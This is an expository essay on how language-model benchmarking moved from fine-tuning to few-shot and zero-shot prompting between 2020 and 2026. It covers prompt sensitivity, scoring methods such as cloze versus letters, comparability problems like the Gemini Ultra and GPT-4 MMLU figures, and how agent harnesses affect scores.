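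Zero-shot and few-shot evaluation solve only part of this problem. They remove fine-tuning, which gave models most of their opportunity to learn patterns specific to one dataset. But they still don't restrict the pre-training corpus, and they make the score depend almost entirely on it. BERT trained on 3.3 billion words and GPT-3 on 300 billion word fragments, so a table that includes both compares amounts of training text as well as methods. This also weakens the comparison with people that Brown and colleagues gave as a reason for prompting, because a person and a model that can both do a task after one example have had very different amounts of earlier practice. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this in their discussion of limitations. Citing Linzen, they wrote that GPT-3 had come closer to people in the number of examples it needs at test time, but had still seen far more text than a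 person reads or hears in a lifetime.

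## How reporting changed between 2020 and 2026

When the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, most published scores on language benchmarks came from fine-tuned models. Within about two years, developers of the largest models mainly reported scores from prompting, usually with demonstrations in the prompt. By 2025, most of them had stopped including demonstrations.

### A benchmark without a training set

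*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, September 2020) introduced the benchmark now known as MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources such as practice exams. Each subject has five questions to use as demonstrations and at least 100 for the test. MMLU has no large training set, so researchers cannot fine-tune a model on the benchmark's own training data, as Devlin and colleagues did with BERT.

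Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a training set would be a poor way to teach these subjects. One American legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes, but fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions are available, too few to teach all of the law. They tested this on a small scale with RoBERTa, a small relative of BERT with 125 million weights. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 extra law questions, it got 32.8% of the professional law questions right, where guessing gets 25%. Additional pre-training on 1.6 million case summaries raised this only to 36.1%.

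MMLU also gave few-shot scores a different purpose. Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that a model had already read about the subjects during pre-training, and wanted to measure how much of that knowledge it could use. A high MMLU score is therefore evidence of what a model learned from its training text, but only weak evidence of how it would do on tasks the text didn't cover.

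Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on their benchmark through OpenAI's API, which runs a model on the company's computers and returns its output. The largest version scored 43.9% with five demonstrations and about 37.7% with none. UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion weights, scored 48.9%. Its developers had fine-tuned it on other question-answering datasets, so it had trained on this type of task but not on this benchmark. A fine-tuned model with a sixteenth of GPT-3's weights therefore outscored prompted GPT-3 on the first benchmark made for prompting. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless expected their way of testing to spread as models improved.

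### How prompted scores became the norm

By December 2021, developers could fill most of a results table with tasks made for prompting. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) introduced Gopher, DeepMind's base model with 280 billion weights, and tested it on 152 tasks, including 57 from MMLU and 62 from BIG-bench. BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks, open to contributions from anyone. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that these tasks are mainly for testing pre-trained models without task-specific fine-tuning, so even a task with very few examples can give a meaningful score. Such a task would have been useless under the older procedure, which needed enough examples to train on.

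The main comparison also shifted from fine-tuned systems to other language models. Gopher's headline result was that it beat earlier language models on 100 of the 124 tasks where a comparison was possible. Fine-tuned systems appeared as reference points in the more detailed tables. On the high-school part of RACE, a set of English exam questions that GPT-3 had done badly on, Gopher scored 71.6%, a record for language models. The best known system, a fine-tuned one built on a model with 223 million weights, scored 90.5%. Rae and colleagues thought that fine-tuning might produce better reading comprehension, or that the dataset might contain patterns a fine-tuned model could exploit.

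Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) wrote in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* that papers on most record-breaking models now reported only zero-shot and few-shot results. Their examples included Gopher and PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion weights. The claim slightly overstates the case for PaLM, because its developers also published fine-tuned scores on SuperGLUE, but most of their results came from prompting.

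These scores were still hard to compare. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) reviewed published results for more than 40 models and found that some accuracies on the same benchmark came from fine-tuning and others from prompting. The original papers on T5, a Google model with 11 billion weights, and on a model from Anthropic shared no test dataset. The Stanford researchers therefore ran 30 models from 12 organisations under a single procedure, HELM, using the same prompts and normally five demonstrations. Before HELM, the average model had published results on 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tests. HELM raised this to 96%.

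A single procedure doesn't suit every model. T5's developers hadn't designed it to learn from demonstrations, and Liang and colleagues acknowledged that HELM could be unfair to such models. They also warned that the trends they found might not hold after fine-tuning. Other researchers adopted the procedure anyway. *CALM* (2023), a benchmark for bias in language models, follows HELM in using five random demonstrations and the same prompt format.

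Much of the remaining standardisation came from software. EleutherAI, a research group, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs a chosen benchmark on a chosen model with a default prompt. Its early versions reimplemented the GPT-3 paper's prompts. Its developers, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, wrote in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) that naming the task and the harness version has become a de facto reporting standard.

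EleutherAI had to adapt many older benchmarks to prompting without instructions from their creators. In a timeline of well-known benchmarks, Biderman and colleagues found that current practice matched the original paper for only two, MMLU and the competition problem set MATH. To choose a default, they look first at what the people who train large models do, partly because these developers often keep their models private and anyone who wants a comparable number has to copy their setup. This gave a few companies' testing methods a large influence on how everyone else tests models.

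### The reasons given in 2022

Wang and colleagues gave three reasons for the growing interest in zero-shot use: it needs no labelled examples, it avoids the complexity of fine-tuning and deployment, and it tests generalisation to unseen tasks. The first two are practical benefits, which a company sorting customer emails would get even if the model had seen sorted emails in training. The third reason is scientific and holds only if the tasks were absent from training.

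The practical case for prompting over fine-tuning gets stronger as models grow. At two bytes per weight, Gopher takes up about 560 gigabytes. Training it also requires two running statistics for every weight, which brings the total to 2.5 tebibytes by Rae and colleagues' figures, or the entire memory of 160 of the processor cores they used. Fine-tuning it in BERT's style for 50 tasks would produce 50 separate copies totalling 28 terabytes, whereas prompting needs only one copy. Methods that train only a small number of added weights need much less memory and storage, but they still need labelled examples.

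In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe the experiments they used to plan BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion weights. To choose between designs and between collections of training text, they compared average zero-shot accuracy across 27 tasks in EleutherAI's evaluation harness. They ruled out fine-tuning for these comparisons because it is difficult above 100 billion weights and because people were unlikely to use the finished model that way. They considered zero-shot tests sufficient without few-shot ones because they found a correlation of 0.93 between GPT-3's zero-shot and few-shot performance across its different sizes.

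This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because larger versions of GPT-3 generally did better in both settings, and any two scores that improve with size will correlate across sizes. Results in the two settings can still differ greatly on individual tasks. For example, demonstrations improved GPT-3's score a lot on WebQuestions but very little on RACE. The correlation also does not measure how well prompted scores predict fine-tuned ones.

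Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that a base model's zero-shot scores can be a poor guide to its scores after instruction tuning. They trained models of several designs, with 5 billion weights or more, on the same amount of text and tested them on 30 datasets. Immediately after pre-training, left-to-right models like GPT-3 had the best zero-shot scores. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on many other tasks written as prompts, the approach behind the instruction-tuned models FLAN and T0. After this, the best zero-shot scores came from models that, like BERT, had been pre-trained to fill in gaps and could read the input in both directions. A developer who chose a design by testing base models would therefore have picked the wrong one for an instruction-tuned model, at least at this size.

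Limited access to models also favoured prompting. An outsider can fine-tune a model only with its weights or through a fine-tuning service, if the developer offers one, whereas prompting works on any model that accepts text. Of the 30 models HELM evaluated, 10 had weights that anyone could download and 17 were available only through a company's API. The other three were private models whose owners gave the Stanford researchers access. It would have been nearly impossible to fine-tune all 30 in the same way.

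APIs also affected how researchers scored answers. The usual method for a multiple-choice question was to compare the probabilities that a model assigned to the options, and all 152 of Gopher's tests depended on probabilities. Biderman and colleagues point out that many APIs don't provide these probabilities. Without them, the tester has to let the model write a reply and then find the answer in it, which is much easier if the model follows instructions.

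### From few-shot to zero-shot

A base model may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, and including demonstrations in the prompt helps prevent this. In HELM's experiments on the number of demonstrations, scores rose clearly from no demonstrations to one on every test except news summarisation, and some zero-shot scores were 0%. Adding more, up to 16, gave no consistent benefit across models and tests. This fits the idea that demonstrations mainly supplied the format, because a model learning the task itself from them should have kept improving with more.

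Instruction-tuned models are already trained to answer questions, so demonstrations help them less and can even lower their scores. *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* (2023) compared chat models' scores on school subjects with and without five demonstrations. With demonstrations, GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, scored lower in Chinese, chemistry, politics and geography, and ChatGLM 6B, a smaller Chinese model, scored lower in every school subject. The paper suggests the demonstrations may have confused the models.

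Developers came to similar conclusions. In 2024 OpenAI released simple-evals, a set of programs for running benchmarks. In the accompanying notes, OpenAI described few-shot prompts as a carryover from testing base models and preferred plain zero-shot instructions as closer to real use. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the scores of its model R1, and advised users to describe the problem and the output format instead.

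In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert puts the end of the transition at about the same time. When Lambert and colleagues trained the open model Tülu 3 in the summer of 2024, many of their tests were still a mixture of zero-shot and few-shot. Lambert says that by early 2025 "everyone was using zero-shot prompting", and that demonstrations are now very rare for models with any training beyond pre-training. This is one practitioner's recollection, not a count of published results, but OpenAI's and DeepSeek's statements support it. It doesn't apply to base models, which still need demonstrations.

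Detailed instructions became the main way to set the answer format. Tülu 3's prompt for MMLU includes instructions to reason concisely and to finish with a fixed sentence containing the letter of the answer. The instruction about the sentence appears both before and after the question, and scoring depends on an exact match.

Developers may already have fine-tuned their models on a benchmark's own training set, so removing the demonstrations didn't make these tests purer measures of generalisation than GPT-3's. Lambert points out that the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, are high-quality data, so a developer that doesn't use those benchmarks to track progress can reasonably train on them. Testing that model on GSM8K without demonstrations would still count as zero-shot.

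### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

In December 2023, while conventions were still changing, Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU. The Gemini Team (2023), in *Gemini*, gave its score as 90.04%, against a previous best of 86.4%, which was GPT-4's score, and an estimated 89.8% for experts. But the two models' scores came from different procedures. The team's results table also had the figures for a like-for-like comparison:

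| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 ahead by 2.7 points |
| 32 sampled chains of reasoning | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra ahead by 2.75 points |

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in the ordinary five-shot test. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% using chain of thought, a technique in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Gemini Ultra answered each question this way 32 times. If enough of the answers agreed, the procedure used the shared answer. Otherwise, it used the model's most likely answer without written reasoning. The Gemini team set the required level of agreement using MMLU's validation questions.

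The longer procedure added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score and only 0.9 to GPT-4's, which reversed their order. GPT-4 led with a conventional five-shot prompt, and Gemini Ultra led when both models used far more computation per question. Neither lead is likely to be due to chance, since MMLU has 14,079 test questions and the standard error of each score is only about 0.3 points. Comparing Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with GPT-4's 86.4% doesn't show which model did better under either procedure, because the first score comes from the longer procedure and the second from the five-shot test.

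The claim about human experts also depends on the longer procedure, because Gemini Ultra's five-shot score is six points below the expert figure. That figure is rough, because Hendrycks and colleagues based it on 95th-percentile human scores from the real exams where these were available, and on educated guesses elsewhere.

### Reasoning, tools and agents

Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before every answer, so extra computation at test time has become routine. These models usually score best when their output includes some randomness, which makes results vary from one run to the next. Researchers therefore sample several answers per question and combine them. One common measure is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Lambert gives the standard way to estimate it: sample $n$ answers to a problem, with $n$ at least as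 large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over all problems. The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. If a model gets 3 answers out of 10 right on some problem, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 92%.

Similar labels can also refer to different scoring methods. An "avg@32" score is the average accuracy over 32 attempts, while the 32 in Gemini Ultra's MMLU result was the number of answers counted in a vote. A reader who knows only that a test was zero-shot can't tell which method produced the score.

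Many of the benchmarks that developers now emphasise consist of long tasks instead of questions. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a software project and a description of a problem, and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. The tasks in GDPval come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Agent software, which Lambert calls a harness, carries out the model's commands, returns the results and manages what stays in the prompt. A single attempt can take hours.

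An agentic coding test can count as zero-shot by the GPT-3 paper's definitions, but the label describes very little of the procedure. The result also depends on the tools, the time limit, the amount of text the model may produce and the agent software. Changing these can take a model from failing nearly every task to passing nearly every one. While working on a bug, the model can also read the project's documentation, study how the programmers solved similar problems and run its own tests. By the time it submits a solution, its prompt may contain many worked examples that the tester did not supply.

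Cost makes these results harder to check. Liang and colleagues spent about $38,000 on commercial APIs for all of HELM, plus computing time for the open models. Lambert reports that running a modern set of agent tasks thoroughly can cost more than $100,000. Biderman and colleagues had already complained in 2024 that the expense of testing through APIs most burdens independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible.

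The type of task is often familiar to the model too. According to Lambert, leading developers train their models inside their own agent software, and training and testing increasingly share the same code for setting up tasks. With GPT-3, it was unclear whether the pre-training text happened to contain examples of a task. When a developer trains a model to fix bugs in software projects, it includes that type of task deliberately. A good score on SWE-bench Verified can then show that the model generalises to new bugs and new projects, but not to a new type of task.

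## Experiments that change the prompt

A model's score on a prompted test depends partly on how the tester words the prompt and reads the answer. Small changes to either can move the score by more than the usual gap between competing models. A model may therefore score low because the prompt was poor, or high partly because of what the tester already knew about the task.

### How an answer becomes a score

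Testers score multiple-choice questions in two main ways. They can compute the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and count the most probable option as its answer, or they can let the model write a reply and look for the answer in it.

A tester who compares probabilities must also decide whether the prompt lists the options, as Gu, Tafjord and colleagues explain in *OLMES* (2024). If the prompt lists them with letters, the tester compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". In the cloze method, the prompt leaves the options out, and the tester puts each one in turn after "Answer:" and compares the probabilities of their full text. Brown and colleagues used the cloze method for GPT-3 because it gave much better results.

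The cloze method is biased towards short options, because a model's probability for an option is the product of its probabilities for each word fragment, and every extra fragment lowers the product. The usual correction is to divide the logarithm of the option's probability by the number of fragments. Another is to divide the option's probability by its probability after the word "Answer:" with no question, which corrects for options that are unlikely in any context.

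Suppose the question is "Castries is the capital of which country?" and a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Option | Fragments | Probability after the question | Log-probability | Log-probability per fragment | Probability after "Answer:" alone | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0.05 | **−3.00** | −3.00 | 0.0005 | 4.61 |
| Saint Lucia | 2 | 0.04 | −3.22 | −1.61 | 0.000002 | **9.90** |
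| the United States of America | 5 | 0.004 | −5.52 | **−1.10** | 0.0001 | 3.69 |

France has the highest raw probability. Dividing by length puts the United States first, because "States" is almost certain after "the United", which raises the average. Only the ratio gives the correct answer, Saint Lucia. The model and everything it computed about the question are the same in all three cases.

On most multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues scored each candidate answer by dividing its log-probability by its length. On three datasets they instead divided the answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question, because this gave better results on the development set. Labelled examples therefore helped them choose the scoring rule.

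The choice between letters and cloze can matter even more. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Meta reported 78.6% for Llama 3 8B using letters, while a public leaderboard reported 60.2% using cloze. Both tests used 25 demonstrations. Gu and colleagues found that weak models score at chance with letters but clearly above chance with cloze, while strong models score higher with letters. They also tested OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU during its pre-training. Its cloze score was already above chance while its score with letters stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion word fragments, so before then a test with letters could not have shown that it knew anything about the subjects.

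A dispute in 2023 showed how easily such differences go unnoticed. Users of a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face saw that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that all claimed to run MMLU with five demonstrations:

| Model | Original program (compares the four letters) | HELM (checks the letter the model writes) | EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 (compares each letter plus its full answer) |
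|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by about seven points under two of the programs and loses by four under the third. The programs' prompts also differed slightly, for instance in whether they named the subject, so scoring may not explain all of the difference between their results. EleutherAI later changed its program to match the original.

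The original program is also more lenient than HELM's, because it gives a point if the right letter is more probable than the other three, even if the model would have written an unrelated word.

### What the tester adds to a zero-shot test

Testers often know things about a task that they don't put into words, and this knowledge can raise a zero-shot score. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, GPT-2's usual mistake was to choose a word that couldn't end the sentence. Radford and colleagues added a filter that ruled out stop words, very common words that rarely end a sentence, and GPT-2's accuracy rose from 52.66% to 63.24%. The best earlier result was 59.23%, so GPT-2 beat it only with the filter. A restriction also helped the earlier system, which could choose only words that appeared in the passage.

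The example pairs in GPT-2's translation prompts also indicated the task. Radford and colleagues wrote them in the form "english sentence = french sentence", ended the prompt with a new English sentence and an equals sign, and took the first sentence that GPT-2 generated as the translation. They made some adaptations even for language modelling, removing oddities left by earlier processing, such as detached punctuation, from many of the datasets. This lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

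*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) points out that the developers of the image model CLIP used ImageNet's own training set, which has 1.28 million labelled pictures, to tune the prompts and label names for its zero-shot test on ImageNet. The developers reported that tuning the prompts alone added 5% to CLIP's accuracy.

The most natural instruction for a task doesn't always give the best results, so testers can't rely on it. Orlanski (2022), in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, took 95 prompts written for about 20 different tasks, adapted them to a common form and tried them all on eight datasets with a 3-billion-weight version of the instruction-tuned model T0. The prompts written for a dataset gave the best results on only one of the eight. On RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, RTE's own prompts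 had a median accuracy of 61.4%, while prompts borrowed from a maths dataset had 73.3%. Many of the other differences were small and close to chance, and the study tested only one small model. But if the model worked out the task from its description, the accurate descriptions should have given the best results more often.

### Which demonstrations, and in what order

Demonstrations give the model more information about the task, but the tester has to choose which ones to use and in what order. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) drew ten random sets of four demonstrations from SST-2, a film-review task. They tested a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights on each set in every possible order. Reordering the same four demonstrations could change its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best fine-tuned systems. Accuracy still varied with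 16 demonstrations.

"Calibrate Before Use" traced much of the variation in few-shot accuracy between prompts to three biases. GPT-3 tends to repeat whichever label is most common in the prompt. It also favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative. Finally, it prefers words that are common in its training text. In a 14-way topic task with equal numbers of each topic, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

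These biases mostly shift all of a model's answers in one direction. With one SST-2 prompt, the model called far too many reviews positive, but it still gave "positive" a higher probability for positive reviews than for negative ones. When Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 68%, the model got 94% right. It could already tell the two kinds of review apart, and its poor score came from the 50% threshold.

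Finding that line normally takes labelled data, but Zhao and colleagues estimated it by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", after the demonstrations. An unbiased model would give "positive" a probability of 50%, but in one case the model gave it 61.8%. They then divided the model's probabilities for real sentences by those for the content-free input. If a review gets 60% for positive and 40% for negative, the adjusted values are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the label changes to negative. This adjustment raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

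Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, looked for ways of ordering demonstrations that work well in general and found none. They tested all 24 orders of four SST-2 demonstrations on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest. The rank correlation of the orders' scores between the versions of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights was 0.05, so how well an order works on one barely predicts how well it works on the other. By comparison, fine-tuning a model again from a different random starting point usually changes its score by less than one point.

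Larger models were less sensitive to the prompt on some tasks. On SST-2, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 10.7 points for the smaller GPT-3 and only 0.6 for the largest. But on Subj, a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, it was still 7.3 points for the largest model. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the effect of choosing demonstrations from the effect of ordering them, and finds that order is still important and that universally good orders are hard to identify.

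### Formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only formatting that carries no meaning: the capitals in a label such as "Passage", the punctuation and spacing around it, and whether an option appears as "(A)" or "[A]". They kept the instruction, the demonstrations and their order fixed. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and measured the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

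The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Some of the median spread is due to chance, because ten independent scores of around 50% on 1,000 items each would typically span about five points. Chance can't explain the larger spreads. In every setting with LLaMA-2 models, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning didn't eliminate the effect. GPT-3.5, a chat model, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 formats.

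Formatting can also change which model scores higher. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B and found that when one led by at least two points on a task, a different format gave the other a lead of at least two points 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

Some of this variation comes from how testers extract answers. The figures above come from comparing the probabilities of the valid options, which always yields a valid answer. When Sclar and colleagues instead required the model's written output to begin with the exact answer, the spreads were even larger, partly because some formats led models to write something that wasn't a valid option. More forgiving extraction would reduce the variation caused by invalid answers, but not the rest, because the spreads were large even when comparing probabilities.

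### Is a carefully chosen prompt still few-shot?

If results vary this much with the prompt, testers will look for a good one. Perez and colleagues argue that this search can mean a result is no longer few-shot. A researcher who tries a dozen prompts on a thousand labelled validation examples, then reports a result with five demonstrations, has used 1,005 labelled examples, and could have trained a model on them. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning, and say it should be compared with supervised training on the same amount of data. In true few-shot learning, the researcher makes every decision using only the five examples.

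They tested how well a researcher could choose a prompt under that restriction, using two standard methods. Let $D$ be the $N$ available examples, with inputs $x_i$ and answers $y_i$. Cross-validation puts all the examples but one in the prompt, measures how well the model predicts the answer to the one left out, and repeats this for each example:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{\text{without } i}).$$

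Minimum description length predicts each answer from only the examples that come before it:

$$\text{MDL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{1}, \ldots, D_{i-1}).$$

The name comes from data compression, where more predictable answers take fewer bits to send. With either method, the researcher picks the prompt with the lowest value. Perez and colleagues averaged both values over all 120 orders of five examples, so that a lucky order wouldn't decide the result.

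Their main test was LAMA, which checks factual recall for 41 relations such as place of birth. They tested nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families, with about 12 prompts for each relation. Prompts chosen using the five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompts on average. They were slightly better than prompts picked at random, closing 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for guessing. The chosen prompt also had about a 27% chance of being roughly 13% worse than the average one. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve the results.

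The true gap is probably somewhat smaller than 5 to 7 points. Each prompt's accuracy was measured on 120 test examples, and the "best" prompt was the one that scored highest on them, so its score includes some luck. But researchers benefit from the same luck when they pick a prompt by its score on a benchmark and then report that score.

Perez and colleagues also tested ADAPET, then the leading few-shot system on SuperGLUE. ADAPET fine-tunes a model on 32 examples per task, and its developers had chosen its settings using validation data. When Perez and colleagues chose two of these settings using only the 32 examples, scores dropped by 2 to 10% across the eight tasks. The average fell from 77.2 with the best settings to about 73, below the scores of two older systems that ADAPET had appeared to beat. However, the comparison used the older systems' published scores and didn't test them in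 the same way.

GPT-3's few-shot prompts were also partly tuned in this way. Where a dataset had separate development and test sets, Brown and colleagues tried a few different numbers of demonstrations on the development set and used the best one on the test set. Where the test answers were private, they mostly reported development-set scores. Perez and colleagues would count the development examples as well as the 10 to 100 demonstrations in the prompt. Tuning the number of demonstrations probably raised GPT-3's scores only a little, since choosing among a few prompt lengths is a much weaker form of selection than searching over wordings, and more demonstrations usually helped anyway. Still, the label "few-shot" understates how much labelled data went into the results.

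Lu and colleagues suggested a way to choose an order for the examples without more labels. They noticed that most bad orders make a model give nearly all inputs the same label, so they had the model generate its own unlabelled test inputs, ran every order on them, and preferred the orders whose predicted labels were most evenly spread. On SST-2 this raised the largest GPT-2's average accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method relies on the true labels being roughly balanced, which is another thing the tester has to know about the task.

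### Fixed protocols and ranges of scores

One response is to fix every choice in advance and use the same choices for every model. Gu and colleagues designed OLMES to do this for ten multiple-choice benchmarks, after finding that published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 2 13B ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%. OLMES specifies the exact wording of the prompt, five hand-picked demonstrations per task and a length correction for each dataset. It tests each model with both answer letters and the cloze method and keeps the higher score, so that weak models don't fail only because they can't answer by letter.

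Gu and colleagues chose the length corrections by checking which worked best for 15 models on the benchmarks themselves. Perez and colleagues would count that as tuning. This does less harm here because every model gets the same correction, and on average the chosen correction scored within about a point of the best one for each model.

Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) ran MMLU with simple, standardised prompts and published every prompt and prediction, partly because developers had used unusual procedures, as Google did for Gemini Ultra.

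A fixed protocol makes scores reproducible, but its prompt format can still favour some models over others. Sclar and colleagues found that the formats that suit one model are only weakly related to those that suit another, and they recommend reporting the range of scores across many formats. Their program, FormatSpread, limits the cost by testing each format on small batches of items, then using most of its remaining evaluations on the formats that look best, and afterwards on those that look worst. With GPT-3.5, this cost less than $10 per task on average.

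Gu and colleagues' own checks suggest that OLMES scores stay stable under small changes in wording or in the choice of demonstrations, as long as the prompt is natural and the demonstrations are clean and balanced. The two findings are compatible if much of the spread comes from awkward formats and badly chosen examples. But OLMES covers only multiple-choice tests of base models. Most developers now test their models by extracting answers from written reasoning, which OLMES doesn't standardise.

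### The software around an agent

For agents, the prompt is only one part of what the tester controls. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games, unrelated to the ARC-Challenge science questions. An agent sees coloured grids of 64 by 64 squares and a list of available actions, but is not told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists some of the choices that the benchmark leaves open in the surrounding software, or harness: whether to present the grid as an image, as text or as a summary of what changed, and how to handle the model's memory, tools and planning.

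Scores compare the agent's efficiency with a person's. If a typical successful player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

so an agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's report, describes an early experiment in which the benchmark's developers hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a version of the game TR87, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without that harness. From results like these, the report concludes that models can perceive the games well enough through the standard interface, and that gains from a specially built harness don't carry over to unseen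 games. The first conclusion follows directly from the TR87 result. The second is less clear from this example, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the report names as targets, so the harness seems to have carried over to one new game but not the other.

The official ranking at launch used no harness, because the developers wanted to measure how a model handles a new kind of task without a person's strategy for it built into the surrounding software. Every model got the same short instruction and no tools, and the best score on the games used for the ranking was 0.50%.

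Choosing not to use a special harness also affects a model's score, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but these settings contain no advice about the games, and its own products use them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now accepts similar settings. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from a standard harness, which carries forward notes that the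 model chooses to keep, and from a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

More elaborate software raises scores much further. *Schema* (2026) describes a harness in which the model writes a program that simulates the game's rules and checks the program against everything the model has seen so far. On the 25 public games, four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with the basic harness and between 86.1% and 99.2% with this one. The paper concludes that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments if they have the right harness.

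The scores fit that conclusion, but results on the public games can't establish it, because anyone designing a harness can play those games first. This makes the games equivalent to Perez and colleagues' validation examples. For example, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. The private games are a stronger test because they are harder and their rules overlap little with those of the public games. A harness should keep most of its advantage on the private games if it contains only general methods, and lose it if it was shaped by the public ones.

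## Experiments that test whether models learn a new task or recognise an old one

A model that scores well on a prompted test may have learned the task from the prompt, or it may have learned the task in training and used the prompt only to recognise it. Brown and colleagues treated this as an open question about GPT-3 and described a range of possibilities. At one end, the training text contains demonstrations from the same source as the test items. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts a general ability such as answering questions to a particular style. At the far end, it learns a skill "entirely de novo" from the prompt alone.

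How far GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt, rather than recognising one from pre-training, may differ from task to task. Brown and colleagues were sure that it had learned to translate during pre-training, though perhaps from text very different from the test. They thought it more likely that GPT-3 learned to unscramble words and use invented words from the prompt. They added that it isn't clear which skills people learn from scratch either.

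### Holding out whole types of task

One approach is to fine-tune a model on many types of task and then test it on a type left out of the fine-tuning. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) did this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, using a Google base model with 137 billion weights. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and inference (deciding whether one text implies another), and rewrote the examples as instructions. To test inference, they fine-tuned the model only on other clusters. They repeated this for each cluster they tested, so FLAN, their name for the result, is a set of models, each fine-tuned without the type of task it was tested on.

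They also left out clusters of tasks that were too similar to the test tasks. Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases is a lot like deciding whether one implies the other, so the model they tested on inference had not been trained on either task.

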